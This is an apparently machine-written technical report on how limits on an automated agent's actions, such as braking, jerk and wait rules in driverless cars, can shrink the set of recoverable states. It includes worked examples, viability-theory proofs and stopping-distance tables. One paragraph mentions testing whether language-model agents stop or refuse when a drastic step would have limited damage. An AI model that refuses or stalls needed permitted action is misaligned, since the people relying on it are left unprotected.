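# Action constraints that remove an AI agent's emergency options

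## Why a limit on actions can make an agent less safe

An action constraint is a rule that limits what an automated agent may do. The agent can be any system that chooses its own actions from moment to moment, such as a driverless car, an aircraft's flight computer or a program that trades shares. Engineers add these rules to make the agent smooth, cautious or predictable. For example, they may limit how hard a car can brake, or require a trading program to ask its owner before it sells everything. Usually the rule does no harm, because the agent doesn't need the actions it excludes. But in an emergency, hard braking or a sudden swerve may be the only way left to prevent a disaster.

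Designers cannot just drop the rules, because an agent that reacts violently to a false alarm is also dangerous. In May 2026 Hyundai decided to recall 421,078 cars in the United States whose automatic braking could engage earlier than drivers expected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, lists 376 reports from owners and others, including four of crashes in which a closely following vehicle ran into the braking car, with four alleged injuries. But an agent that is never allowed to react violently cannot escape an emergency that requires it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the automated Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 was running under rules that held back its emergency braking.

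### Recoverable states and the viability kernel

An agent's *state* is everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what happens next. For a car approaching a wall, the state is its speed and its distance from the wall. The *permitted actions* are those the design allows in a given state, as opposed to all those the machine could physically carry out. The *failure set* contains the states the agent must never enter, such as a collision or an empty bank account. A state is *recoverable* if some sequence of permitted actions starting there avoids the failure set forever. The *viability kernel* is the set of all recoverable states.

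Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Viability of Future Actions* that some states outside the failure set still lead inevitably into it. For moving robots, Fraichard and Asama's *Inevitable collision states* defines an inevitable collision state as one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever the robot does next. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a robotic vehicle travelling at 100 km/h, two metres from a large wall.

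In symbols, let *f* be the law of motion, so that taking action *u* in state *x* produces the next state *f*(*x*, *u*). Write *X* for the acceptable states and *U* for the permitted actions. The kernel, in the form that *VBOC* (2023) uses for robot arms, is then

V = { x₀ in X : there are actions u₀, u₁, u₂, … in U that keep every later state x₁, x₂, x₃, … in X }.

By this definition, the kernel depends on which actions are permitted. Kaynama and Oishi (2013), in *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel*, show this dependence in their notation by listing the input set *U* next to the set of acceptable states. A designer who shrinks *U* may therefore shrink the kernel without changing the machine or its surroundings. The *full kernel* results when every physically possible action is allowed, and the *restricted kernel* results when only the permitted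 actions are.

The same problem occurs outside vehicles. *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (2021) computes a kernel for a lake and a neighbouring farm, and shows states from which even the most severe control cannot keep the system within bounds. One remedy it lists is to allow more effective controls that the rules currently exclude.

### A car on a track

A car drives along a track of cells with a wall at the end. In each step it moves *v* cells, where *v* is its speed, and then either keeps its speed or cuts it by at most *b*. The car fails if its next move is longer than the free track ahead.

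With *b* = 2, a car at speed 4 moves 4 cells, drops to speed 2, moves 2 more and stops, using 6 cells. From speeds 1, 2, 3 and 4, the car needs 1, 2, 4 and 6 free cells. With *b* = 1, a car at speed 4 moves 4, 3, 2 and then 1, so the free cells needed from the same four speeds are 1, 3, 6 and 10.

Now the car starts at speed 4 with 8 free cells ahead. If it may cut its speed by 2 each step, it stops with 2 cells to spare. If it may cut its speed by only 1, it has 4 cells left at speed 3 after one step and 1 cell left at speed 2 after the next, and it hits the wall on the third move. Under the tighter limit, the crash was unavoidable from the start, even though the car was undamaged and had 8 clear cells ahead.

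A computer can find the kernel by deletion, without anyone adding up stopping distances. It starts with every state outside the failure set and deletes each state from which no permitted action leads to a state still on the list. Each deletion can doom further states, so it repeats the pass. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, used this method on simple models of running, with a grid of 800 by 800 combinations of state and action. For the car with *b* = 1, these are the fewest free cells with which a state survives each round:

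| After round | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |

Round 1 removes the states whose next move hits the wall. Round 2 removes those whose best permitted braking leads to a state removed in round 1, and so on. The car at speed 4 with 8 free cells is removed in round 3, which matches its crash on the third move. Round 5 removes nothing, so the process can stop. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) explains that, for systems of this kind, the states that can last *k* steps always include the kernel, and they are exactly the kernel once requiring one more step removes none of them. With *b* = 2, the removals end after round 2.

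There are 44 states with 0 to 10 free cells and speeds 1 to 4. The car can recover from 31 of them with *b* = 2 and from 24 with *b* = 1. The tighter limit also leaves fewer safe actions in states that remain recoverable. At speed 4 with 10 free cells, the car with *b* = 2 can take any action for one step and still stop in time, whereas the car with *b* = 1 must brake at once and at every step afterwards. Heim and Spröwitz warn that a kernel can be as large as possible and still leave exactly one safe action in each state, and that a controller for such a system is hard to design and very sensitive to uncertainty.

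The restricted car can compensate by braking earlier when it sees an obstacle from far away, but not when the state changes abruptly. On an open track, it sees the wall from 30 cells away and begins to slow at 10 cells instead of 6. But if a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, the free distance suddenly falls from 30 cells to 8, and no earlier caution about the wall will help.

### Strength, suddenness and timing

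Designers limit actions for different purposes. A *comfort constraint* caps how strong or sudden an action may be, for the sake of smoothness. A *conservatism constraint* forbids, delays or requires approval for drastic or unusual actions, for the sake of caution. (The word can mislead. Hyundai's filing describes its braking software as "conservatively tuned" because it braked early; a conservatism constraint pulls the other way.)

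Either sort of constraint can limit an action's strength, suddenness or timing. A strength limit caps the size of the action, as *b* does. A suddenness limit caps how fast the action may change. For vehicles, engineers usually state this as a limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, measured in metres per second cubed. A timing limit leaves the action available but makes the agent wait, either for a fixed period or until somebody approves.

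Jerk limits set for comfort alone are low. *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses 0.9 m/s³ as the comfort limit in either direction. A car held to that limit in every situation would need almost eight seconds to reach hard braking of 7 m/s². Limits on how strongly and how suddenly a car can act often come together, and *Energy Consumption Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles via Positive Control Input Minimization* (2025) reports that tightening both left its planner with far fewer feasible ways to drive.

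Timing rules can be a legitimate part of a safety system. An older European Union rule on automatic emergency braking (EUR-Lex) defines a driver-warning phase directly before the system demands a deceleration of at least 4 m/s². The Uber car in Tempe combined all three limits: 7 m/s² on braking, 5 m/s³ on jerk, and a one-second wait called *action suppression*. Uber had introduced the wait because it was concerned about false alarms.

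The track shows how differently the limits work. Suppose the car is physically able to cut its speed by 2. A strength limit reduces that to 1. A suddenness limit allows a first cut of 1 and cuts of 2 from then on. A timing limit makes the car hold its speed for one step, after which it may brake fully. The free cells it needs are:

| Rule | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 | Speed 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
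| No limit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Strength limit | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Suddenness limit | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| One-step wait | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The car at speed 4 with 8 free cells ahead can just stop in time under the suddenness limit, but not if it has to wait before braking fully, because it then needs 10 cells. If the rule lets it brake gently, by 1, while it waits, it needs only 8 cells and stops in time.

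Limits on how suddenly or when an agent can act also mean that its state must include more information. Two cars in the same place at the same speed may have different options, because one is already braking or has already waited the required time. When Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) added limits on acceleration and jerk to a driving simulator in *Comfort by Construction*, position and speed alone no longer determined what a command would do. They had to give the driving program its previous action and the current bounds as extra inputs.

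### Hard limits and priced limits

An agent can break a *soft constraint* and take a penalty, but it can never break a *hard constraint*. The difference matters most in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Rothenhäusler and colleagues observe that if the designers subtract points for harsh braking, the best strategy still brakes harshly whenever escaping a danger is worth more than the penalty. They count this against soft constraints because comfort is then not guaranteed, but it is also the main reason to prefer soft constraints if emergencies are the concern.

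However, an agent that loses few points for a crash may choose to crash rather than take the penalty for braking. Massiani and colleagues study penalties for failure itself. They prove that a penalty above a certain finite size brings the agent's most probable choices into line with those it would make if failure were strictly forbidden.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues also address the loss of emergency manoeuvres. They argue that their wider set of limits sits at the extremes of human driving, so the car loses only manoeuvres that hardly any human driver would make, and that a designer who wants more margin can loosen the limits. This is a fair point about ordinary traffic, but it does not show which states are recoverable. A manoeuvre that no human would choose may still be the one that avoids the collision, and in their own tests collisions became more frequent when they tightened the limits.

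A hard constraint doesn't reduce safety if it removes only actions that lead out of the kernel, because the kernel stays the same. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) aims for this kind of constraint with a braking criterion, which allows a car to choose only actions after which it could still stop behind the vehicle ahead, even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can. The calculation uses the maximum deceleration of both vehicles. If a comfort rule elsewhere in the software prevents the following car from braking that hard, the guarantee no longer holds unless the car keeps a longer gap.

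### Being unable to act and failing to notice

An agent can also crash when all its actions are available, because it doesn't notice the danger in time. Suppose the car with *b* = 2 is moving at speed 4 with 8 free cells ahead, and its sensors miss the wall for one step. It continues at speed 4 and then has only 4 free cells left, but needs 6 to stop. To an outside observer, this crash looks the same as one caused by a rule that made the car wait.

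To tell the cases apart, one can ask whether any sequence of permitted actions would have avoided the failure if the agent had known its true state throughout. If so, the fault lay in perception or in the choice of action, and a better sensor or decision rule would fix it. If no permitted sequence would have worked but a physically possible one would have, the fault lay in the limit. The two faults, both present in Tempe, can also compound each other. Late recognition leaves less distance for gentle braking, so an agent with poor sensors depends more on its emergency actions.

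### What different kinds of evidence can show

Proofs and calculations, like the one for the track, show what must happen if the model is right. They don't show how often a real agent reaches the states concerned, and they quickly become impractical as the number of variables grows. Kaynama and Oishi say that methods that divide the state space into a grid are practical only up to about four variables.

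Researchers can run the same driving program through thousands of simulated scenes with and without a limit, but the result depends on the simulated physics. In the simulator that Rothenhäusler and colleagues started from, a car could switch from full braking to full throttle within a tenth of a second, and programs learned to avoid collisions by last-second manoeuvres that no passenger would accept. Comparing a limited car with an unlimited one like this can make the limit look more harmful than it would be on a road.

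An accident investigation can reconstruct a single event to the tenth of a second and identify which rule withheld which action, but it cannot show how common such events are. Records of vehicles in service cover far more machines but contain much less detail about each event. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025), which opened a deeper investigation of about 250,000 Daimler trucks, counts 347 reports of braking that may have had no cause, 24 of them involving a crash. These reports are allegations, and the manufacturer maintained that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by about five miles per hour. Complaints are also lopsided because drivers report trucks that brake for no reason, but hardly anyone reports a collision that automatic braking prevented.

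For software agents built on language models, the evidence usually comes from test scenarios. These can show whether an agent stops or refuses when a drastic step would have limited the damage. Nobody can compute a viability kernel (the set of states from which a system can be kept safe) for a company's files, accounts and e-mail, so people have to judge in each scenario whether such a step was available.

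## What viability theory proves about restricted actions

On the track, tightening the braking limit cut the number of recoverable states from 31 to 24. Viability theory, the mathematics of keeping a system within bounds forever, gives results that hold for every system and every limit.

Viability theory grew out of a theorem that the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved in 1942 for systems with no choice of action. An arrow at each point of a region can show how such a system moves from there. The system can stay in the region from every starting point exactly when no arrow on the edge points outward. *The Method of Characteristics Revisited* states this condition in terms of tangent directions, which include those along the edge and those pointing inward.

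*Viability Theorems*, a chapter of Jean-Pierre Aubin's 1991 book on viability theory, extends Nagumo's theorem to systems with a choice of actions. Each state has several arrows, one for each available action, and the system can stay in the region if at least one arrow in every state does not point outward. The proof also needs technical conditions, such as the possible velocities in each state forming a closed, bounded and convex set. Most acceptable regions fail this test somewhere because they include states from which failure is already inevitable. The viability kernel is the largest closed part of the region that passes the test.

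When time runs in steps, the test needs no geometry. Each state in the set must have an action that keeps the system in the set at the next step. Aubin et al. (2011), in *Viability and Capturability*, call this version almost trivial, but they warn that a system in steps can behave very differently from its continuous counterpart. In their example, a quantity *x* grows at the rate *rx*(1 − *x*). In continuous time, *x* stays between 0 and 1 if it starts there. In the stepped version, each step replaces *x* with *rx*(1 − *x*), so with *r* = 5, a value of 0.5 jumps to 1.25. The proofs below use steps, so they apply to a real machine only if the steps describe its motion well, including its motion between steps.

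### Removing actions never enlarges the kernel

Let *A*(*x*) be the set of actions physically possible in state *x*, and let *U*(*x*) be the subset that is permitted. V(*A*) is the full kernel, and V(*U*) is the restricted kernel.

Take any state in V(*U*). Some sequence of permitted actions starting there avoids the failure set forever. Every action in that sequence is also physically possible, so the same sequence shows that the state belongs to V(*A*). Therefore

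V(*U*) ⊆ V(*A*).

The theorem implies that limiting an agent's actions cannot rescue it from a state where failure was already unavoidable. This holds for any limit on any system, in discrete or continuous time. But the theorem concerns what an agent could do, and an agent with more options may still choose worse. A badly trained driving program might crash less often under a braking limit because the limit stops it from braking hard for no reason in front of a lorry.

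### When a limit costs nothing

A set of actions *maintains* a region if, from every state in the region, at least one of those actions keeps the agent in the region. An agent that starts in such a region can stay there forever by picking a suitable action at each step, so any acceptable region that *U* maintains lies inside V(*U*). The restricted kernel is also such a region, because the first step of a successful sequence leads to a state from which the rest of the sequence succeeds.

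This gives an exact condition for a harmless limit:

V(*U*) = V(*A*) if and only if *U* maintains V(*A*).

If the permitted actions maintain the full kernel, then the full kernel lies inside the restricted one. The restricted kernel always lies inside the full one, so the two are equal. Conversely, if the two are equal, the permitted actions maintain the full kernel because they always maintain the restricted one.

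*Viability-Based Guaranteed Safe Robot Navigation* (Bouguerra, Fraichard and Fezari, 2018) uses the standard name *regulation map* for the list of actions in each state that keep the system inside the kernel. A limit makes no state unrecoverable exactly when it leaves at least one action on that list in every state of the full kernel. Such a limit may remove thousands of other actions, although the agent then has less room for error.

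On the track, the limit of 1 on braking fails this condition in only four of the 31 states: speed 2 with 2 free cells, speed 3 with 4, and speed 4 with 6 or 7. There, only a cut of 2 keeps the car in the full kernel. But the limit makes seven states unrecoverable, because three more lead inevitably to one of these four. From speed 4 with 8 free cells, for example, the limited car can do no better than reach speed 3 with 4. A designer who looks only for states where the emergency action is needed immediately will therefore underestimate the loss.

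### Lifting the limit at the edge

The condition suggests a way to keep a limit without losing any recoverable states. The designer keeps the limit in every state where some permitted action leads to a state in the full kernel, and elsewhere lifts it and allows every physically possible action. The kernel under this rule is the same as with no limit.

To prove this, take any state in the full kernel. If the limit is in force there, the rule guarantees that some permitted action keeps the agent in the full kernel. If the limit is off, the agent can use any action in *A*, and at least one keeps it in the full kernel because *A* maintains V(*A*). The new rule therefore maintains the full kernel, so by the previous result it does not shrink the kernel.

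For the car on the track, the rule lifts the braking limit in only four states and makes all seven lost states recoverable again. Starting at speed 4 with 8 free cells, the car brakes gently and reaches speed 3 with 4 free cells. Gentle braking can no longer stop it in time, and this is the last moment when hard braking still can, so the rule lifts the limit and the car cuts its speed by 2. It then moves one more cell and stops at the wall without braking hard again.

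The rule makes the right action available but does not require the car to take it. At speed 4 with 8 free cells, the car may also hold its speed, which leaves it with 4 free cells when it needs 6. A complete design must also block actions that the rule permits but that lead out of the kernel.

The proof also assumes that the model of motion is correct, that the agent knows its state and that somebody has computed the full kernel. An error of one cell is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose the car is at speed 3 with 4 free cells, but its sensors report 5. Gentle braking then appears safe, so the limit stays on, and the car ends up at speed 2 with 1 free cell, from which it cannot stop. A wrong model can also break the guarantee. If the road is icy and the brakes can only cut the speed by 1, lifting the limit has no effect.

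Designers can protect against such errors by lifting the limit earlier. This never makes a recoverable state unrecoverable, since extra actions cannot shrink the kernel, but it allows violent actions in more situations. How much earlier to lift the limit is an engineering question, and the designs described later in the report differ on it.

### Two harmless limits can be fatal together

Add a second lane to the track, with nothing in it. Suppose the car can swerve into this lane only from the 31 states in which it could also have stopped by braking hard. (This is artificial, but it keeps the count simple.) The recoverable states are then:

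| Rule | Recoverable states |
|---|---|
| No limit | 31 |
| No hard braking | 31 |
| No swerving | 31 |
| Neither hard braking nor swerving | 24 |

If only hard braking or only swerving is forbidden, the car can still do the other, so each limit alone passes the test for a harmless limit. But under both limits, the car at speed 4 with 8 free cells hits the wall, as it did on the single-lane track.

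This happens because each limit leaves a different safe action, while the test requires one that all the limits allow. If one team approves the braking limit and another approves the steering limit, a company could certify both correctly and still build a car that crashes. Only a test of the complete set of permitted actions would reveal the problem.

Splitting a system into parts causes the same kind of error. Kaynama and Oishi give an example with two quantities, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that must both stay between −1 and 1. The first changes at the rate *x*₁ + *u* and the second at the rate *x*₂ − *u*, where the single action *u* can be anything from −1 to 1. When both quantities equal 1, only *u* = −1 keeps the first in range and only *u* = +1 keeps the second in range, so no action works for both, even though each could be kept in range on its own.

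In *A Viability Approach for Fast Recursive Feasible Finite Horizon Path Planning*, Liniger and Lygeros found that two safety constraints could conflict for model racing cars. In some positions, a car could avoid an obstacle by passing on the right or stay on the track, but not both, because the track's edge blocked the way past. They therefore required at least one action that was safe with respect to both the obstacle and the track. They note that this condition is necessary but not sufficient, since the two sets of safe actions may not overlap at the next step.

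### Limits on the rate of change

A limit on how fast an agent can change its action makes its current action part of its state, so the viability kernel becomes a set of pairs, each with a physical state and a current action. *Smooth and Heavy Viable Solutions* (Aubin, 1991) develops the theory this way and shows that the set of recoverable pairs grows as the rate limit loosens. Tightening the limit shrinks the set, just as removing actions does.

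*Dynamic Regulation of Controlled Systems, Inertia Principle and Heavy Viable Solutions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1989) works out an economic example in full. Consumption *x* of a scarce good must stay between 0 and a ceiling *b*. Without a price, consumption grows at the rate *ax*. A price *u*, which cannot be negative, reduces that rate to *ax* − *u*.

If the price can jump, it can stay at zero until consumption reaches the ceiling and then leap to *ab*, which stops the growth. If the price can change by at most *c* per unit of time, it must start to rise earlier. The worst case that still works is a price that climbs at full speed and reaches *ab* at the very moment when consumption reaches *b*. Tracing this path back to a price of zero gives the highest consumption from which the system can still recover:

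*x* = (*c*/*a*²)(1 − e^(−*a*²*b*/*c*)).

Aubin and Frankowska call the point at which the price must start to change a "last warning" threshold. With *a* and *b* both set to 1, the formula gives these values:

| Fastest change in price (*c*) | Last warning at a price of zero |
|---|---|
| No limit | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 |

With *c* = 0.25 and a price of zero, the system can no longer avoid exceeding the ceiling once consumption passes about a quarter of it, even though nothing looks wrong yet.

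The rate limit also makes too high a price dangerous, because consumption falls to zero before the price can come down, and then drops below the allowed range. An agent with a rate limit can therefore leave the allowed range by acting too strongly, since it cannot quickly undo what it did.

The same papers study *heavy* solutions, which stay within bounds while changing the action as slowly as possible at every moment. These solutions follow what Aubin and Frankowska call the inertia principle: "keep the controls constant as long as they provide viable solutions". In the example, the price stays constant until consumption reaches the last-warning threshold, then starts to rise. *Heavy viable trajectories of controlled systems* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1985) describes such a change as a "crisis" and notes that if no suitable new action is found in time, the system leaves the allowed region.

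So an agent that can change its action only very slowly can still be safe. But it must respond at the edge of the viability kernel computed with its rate limit, which it reaches before anything visible goes wrong. An agent that waits until it reaches the ceiling must be able to change its action abruptly.

Including the last action in the state also makes the kernel harder to compute. Liniger and Lygeros's path planner chose among 105 combinations of speed and turning, and from each one a car could switch to only about 20 others. A grid of position and heading alone would have had 565,656 points. Because the planner also had to track the current combination, the grid had 59,393,880.

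### When the surroundings are unpredictable

So far, the next state has depended only on the current state and the agent's action, but real roads bend and other drivers make mistakes. A cautious model treats the surroundings as an opponent who tries to force the agent into the failure set. The *discriminating kernel* is the largest set of states in which, for every move the opponent could make, the agent has a reply that keeps it in the set. The results about limits still hold, with "some permitted action" replaced by "some permitted reply to every move".

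In this definition, "reply" means that the agent sees the opponent's move before it acts. If the agent had to act first, it would need a single action that works against every possible move, and the set would usually be smaller.

Liniger and van Gool (2020), in *Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving using an Adversarial Road Model*, apply this to a car that must stay in its lane on an unknown road. The opponent is the road, which can bend in either direction up to a maximum curvature κ. The car's state consists of its distance from the centre of the lane, its heading relative to the lane and its speed. For the sake of comfort, its combined forward and sideways acceleration may not exceed 1.6 m/s². (The limit also keeps the car within the range where their model, which ignores tyre slip, is reasonable.)

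They prove that a car aligned with the lane can stay in it forever if the steering can follow the tightest bend and the speed is low enough. For a car in the centre of the lane, the highest such speed is

*v* = √(*a*/κ),

where *a* is the acceleration limit. The proof gives the car a simple strategy: hold the speed and steer exactly along the bend. The car's position in the lane, its heading and its speed then never change, so it remains in the set.

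If the tightest bend has a radius of 10 metres, the formula allows 4 m/s, or about 14 km/h. A radius of 100 metres allows about 46 km/h. The speed grows with the square root of the acceleration limit, so quadrupling the limit would double the speed, provided the tyres still gripped. These speeds describe a set that is certainly safe, but the true kernel can be larger because it also includes cars not perfectly aligned with the lane.

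Liniger and van Gool then limit how quickly the steering can change. The same set remains safe as long as the road's curvature changes slowly enough for the steering to keep up. The proof assumes that the steering already matches the current bend, so the state must again include the last action.

In this example, the suddenness limit does no harm because engineers built the road with gradual bends, which give the steering time to follow. The proof doesn't cover a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van, because the opponent controls only the road's curvature. Liniger and van Gool leave obstacles and other cars to future work. A model can also give the opponent too much power. If the opponent could place a pedestrian directly in front of the car at any moment, no moving car would be in a recoverable state.

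In simulation, a car that planned only two seconds ahead completed a country road and a city road when each plan had to end in the safe set. It failed when there was no condition on where its plans ended. Another common safeguard requires every plan to end with the car stopped. With two seconds to stop and braking at 1.6 m/s², this would have limited the car to 3.2 m/s.

### What computed kernels can prove

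Most systems have no formula like the one for the lane, so a computer must find the kernel by deleting points from a grid. With 100 values per variable, three variables give a million grid points and six give a trillion. Liniger and van Gool also computed a kernel this way for their three-variable car, and the computation took between 15 and 136 seconds for each maximum curvature.

Maidens, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Lagrangian methods for approximating the viability kernel in high-dimensional systems*, avoid the grid by describing whole sets with shapes such as ellipsoids. Working backwards, they find all the states from which the system can reach the current set in one step, keep those that are acceptable, and repeat. They applied this to a six-variable model of an anaesthetic in children's bodies and a twenty-variable model of heat flow. But their efficient algorithms require convex limits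 and linear systems, in which effects add up, so they do not cover a car close to skidding.

An *outer approximation* of the kernel contains all of it but may include some doomed states, while an *inner approximation* contains only recoverable states but may miss some. Bouguerra and colleagues point out that the usual grid method can wrongly accept doomed states. It checks positions only at the end of each step, so a robot may pass through an obstacle in between, and it counts a state as safe if the next one lands close to a safe grid point. They fixed this by choosing a grid whose points the robot's movements land on exactly and by checking the whole path between points. For their simple robot, the computation took 6 to 20 minutes per scenario.

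Maidens and colleagues guarantee an inner approximation in continuous time by first shrinking the acceptable region. They remove a border as wide as the farthest the system can travel in one time step, so it cannot leave the original region unnoticed between steps.

Neural networks are faster to use but do not preserve the guarantee. Liniger and van Gool trained one to reproduce their computed kernels. On curvatures outside its training data, it wrongly rejected 0.61% of states and wrongly accepted 0.05%. An agent that relies on the network may treat the wrongly accepted states as safe.

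With an outer approximation, the rule that lifts a limit at the edge may lift it too late. With an inner approximation, the proof still works for every state in the approximate set, as long as the physically possible actions can keep the agent in that set. The rule then lifts the limit earlier than necessary, so the agent takes more drastic actions than it needs to. If the actions cannot keep the agent in the set, the guarantee fails even though every state in the set is recoverable, because the agent may have to leave the set and the rule does not cover the states outside it.

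A limit on actions doesn't necessarily remove viable states just because the computed inner approximation of the restricted kernel is smaller than that of the full kernel. The method may have missed more states when computing the restricted kernel. To prove a loss, the designer needs a state that lies inside an inner approximation of the full kernel and outside an outer approximation of the restricted one. The designer can prove that a limit is harmless within some region by showing that the permitted actions can keep the system inside it, without computing either kernel exactly.

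## How much room a braking limit costs: a worked calculation

For most systems, a computer can only approximate the viability kernel. But for a car driving straight at a fixed obstacle, basic physics gives the exact edge of the kernel, which is the car's stopping distance.

### The stopping distance

A car travels at a constant speed *v*. It may decelerate by at most *a*, and its deceleration may grow by at most *j* per second. To stop in the shortest distance, it increases its braking as fast as *j* allows, then holds *a* until it stops. *Critical Zones for Comfortable Collision Avoidance with a Leading Vehicle* (Kovaceva, Murgovski and colleagues, 2023) describes this pattern as a widely used model of how drivers brake to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead.

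The build-up takes *a*/*j* seconds. In that time, the car loses *a*²/(2*j*) of its speed and travels *va*/*j* − *a*³/(6*j*²). Full braking then stops it from the remaining speed in a further (*v* − *a*²/(2*j*))²/(2*a*). The two distances add up to

*d* = *v*²/(2*a*) + *va*/(2*j*) − *a*³/(24*j*²).

The first term is the distance the car would need to stop if it could brake fully at once. The second is the distance it covers at its original speed in *a*/(2*j*) seconds, so a jerk limit acts like a delay of half the build-up time. With *a* = 7 m/s² and *j* = 5 m/s³, that delay is 0.7 seconds. The third term is a small correction, 0.6 metres for these limits, because the car already slows a little during the build-up.

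The formula holds if *v* is at least *a*²/(2*j*), which is 4.9 m/s (18 km/h) for the same limits. A slower car stops before it reaches full braking, after (2*v*/3)√(2*v*/*j*) metres, so raising *a* would not shorten that distance.

If the car must wait *T* seconds to confirm the danger before braking, and holds its speed during the wait, it needs another *vT* metres to stop. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (2025) includes a term of the same form in its stopping distance for a car approaching a stationary vehicle.

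This braking slows the car as much as any permitted action can at every moment, so any other choice leaves it moving at least as fast throughout and carries it at least as far. The state is therefore recoverable if the free distance is at least *d*; otherwise, braking cannot prevent the collision. When the vehicle ahead is moving at a constant speed, the same formula works with the difference between the two speeds in place of *v*.

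The edge also depends on how hard the car is already braking. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) derives a more general formula that includes the car's initial deceleration. With limits of 7 m/s² on deceleration and 5 m/s³ on jerk, a car at 20 m/s needs 42 metres to stop if it is not yet braking, and 33 metres if it is already slowing at 3 m/s².

### What each limit costs

These are the stopping distances from 20 m/s (72 km/h). Like the other calculated figures in this section, they are the author's arithmetic, not measurements.

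| Maximum deceleration | Jerk limit | Wait | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 m/s² | None | None | 22 m |
| 7 m/s² | 20 m/s³ | None | 32 m |
| 7 m/s² | 5 m/s³ | None | 42 m |
| 7 m/s² | 5 m/s³ | 1 s | 62 m |
| 3 m/s² | 0.9 m/s³ | None | 99 m |

The middle three rows use limits from Uber's test cars. The last row combines the comfort limit on jerk from *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* with a deceleration that ordinary drivers seldom exceed. *A Survey of Longitudinal Acceleration Comfort Studies in Ground Transportation Vehicles* (Hoberock, 1976) describes a University of Michigan study in which researchers hid a recorder in the boot of a shared car. Drivers exceeded 0.3 g (2.9 m/s²) in only 2.5% of the 8,934 times they braked.

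The car in the fourth row needs 40 metres more to stop than the car in the first. The lower maximum deceleration accounts for 6 of those metres, the jerk limit for 13 and the wait for 20. If an obstacle appears 50 metres ahead, the car in the fourth row hits it, but would stop in time without the wait.

A designer may care more about how much a small relaxation of each limit would gain. Starting from 7 m/s², 5 m/s³ and a one-second wait, the savings are:

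| Change | At 10 m/s | At 20 m/s | At 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise maximum deceleration to 8 m/s² | 0.2 m | 1.9 m | 5.3 m |
| Raise jerk limit to 6 m/s³ | 1.0 m | 2.2 m | 3.3 m |
| Shorten the wait by 0.1 s | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 3.0 m |

At 10 m/s, stronger braking hardly helps, because the car spends two thirds of its braking time reaching full force. At 30 m/s it helps most, because the first term of the formula grows with the square of the speed, while the distance added by the jerk limit and the delay grows only about in proportion to speed. A slow city shuttle therefore gains more from a looser jerk limit or a shorter delay, and a car on a motorway gains more from stronger braking.

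The comfort limits in the last row of the first table follow the same pattern. Cutting the maximum deceleration from 9 to 3 m/s² increases the stopping distance from 20 m/s by 44 metres, and the jerk limit of 0.9 m/s³ adds another 32. Below about 51 km/h, the jerk limit adds more distance than the cut in deceleration.

A car can make up for gentle braking by keeping a longer gap. Suppose two cars drive at 20 m/s and the one in front suddenly brakes at 9 m/s². If the car behind responds at once, it needs a gap of 20 metres with a braking limit of 7 m/s² and a jerk limit of 5 m/s³, and 76 metres under the comfort limits.

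Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for accepting longer gaps and braking early with limited jerk. False alarms would then no longer jolt the driver or surprise the car behind, so designers could tune the system to miss fewer real dangers. This is a good argument when the danger comes from a vehicle already in view, but not when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

### Where comfort limits come from

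de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023), in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*, measured discomfort directly. They seated 23 people, one at a time, in the front half of a Toyota Yaris mounted on a moving platform. With their eyes closed, the participants felt 136 short pulses of motion forward, backward and to either side. The peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s², and the jerk went up to 15 m/s³.

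After each pulse, the participants gave a number for their discomfort, relative to a reference motion worth 100. At the end, they matched their own numbers to seven labels from "excellent" to "terrible", which made it possible to compare one person's ratings with another's. For smooth forward pulses, the thresholds were:

| Rating | Peak acceleration |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Up to 0.28 m/s² |
| Good | Up to 0.89 m/s² |
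| So-so | Up to 1.23 m/s² |
| Terrible | Above 2.12 m/s² |

The thresholds were 0.10 m/s² lower for backward pulses, which begin like braking, and 0.25 m/s² lower for sideways ones. The figure for "terrible" is an extrapolation, because it is just above the strongest pulse tested.

Jerk mattered much less, and its effect was mostly the opposite of what the researchers expected. Six participants found pulses with higher jerk less comfortable, but twelve found them more comfortable, probably because a pulse with higher jerk and the same peak acceleration ends sooner. De Winkel and colleagues caution that they did not test the abrupt onset of hard braking, and that higher jerk may still increase discomfort.

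Other published thresholds differ widely. Hoberock reviewed eleven studies and concluded that no single profile of acceleration and jerk was clearly acceptable. For public transport, he considered accelerations of 0.11 to 0.15 g (1.1 to 1.5 m/s²) acceptable in most studies, and jerk above 0.30 g per second (2.9 m/s³) unlikely to be acceptable. But in one of the studies, eight managers at General Motors' test track rated car stops averaging 0.266 g (2.6 m/s²) as comfortable, although that is more than the level the Delft participants would have called terrible.

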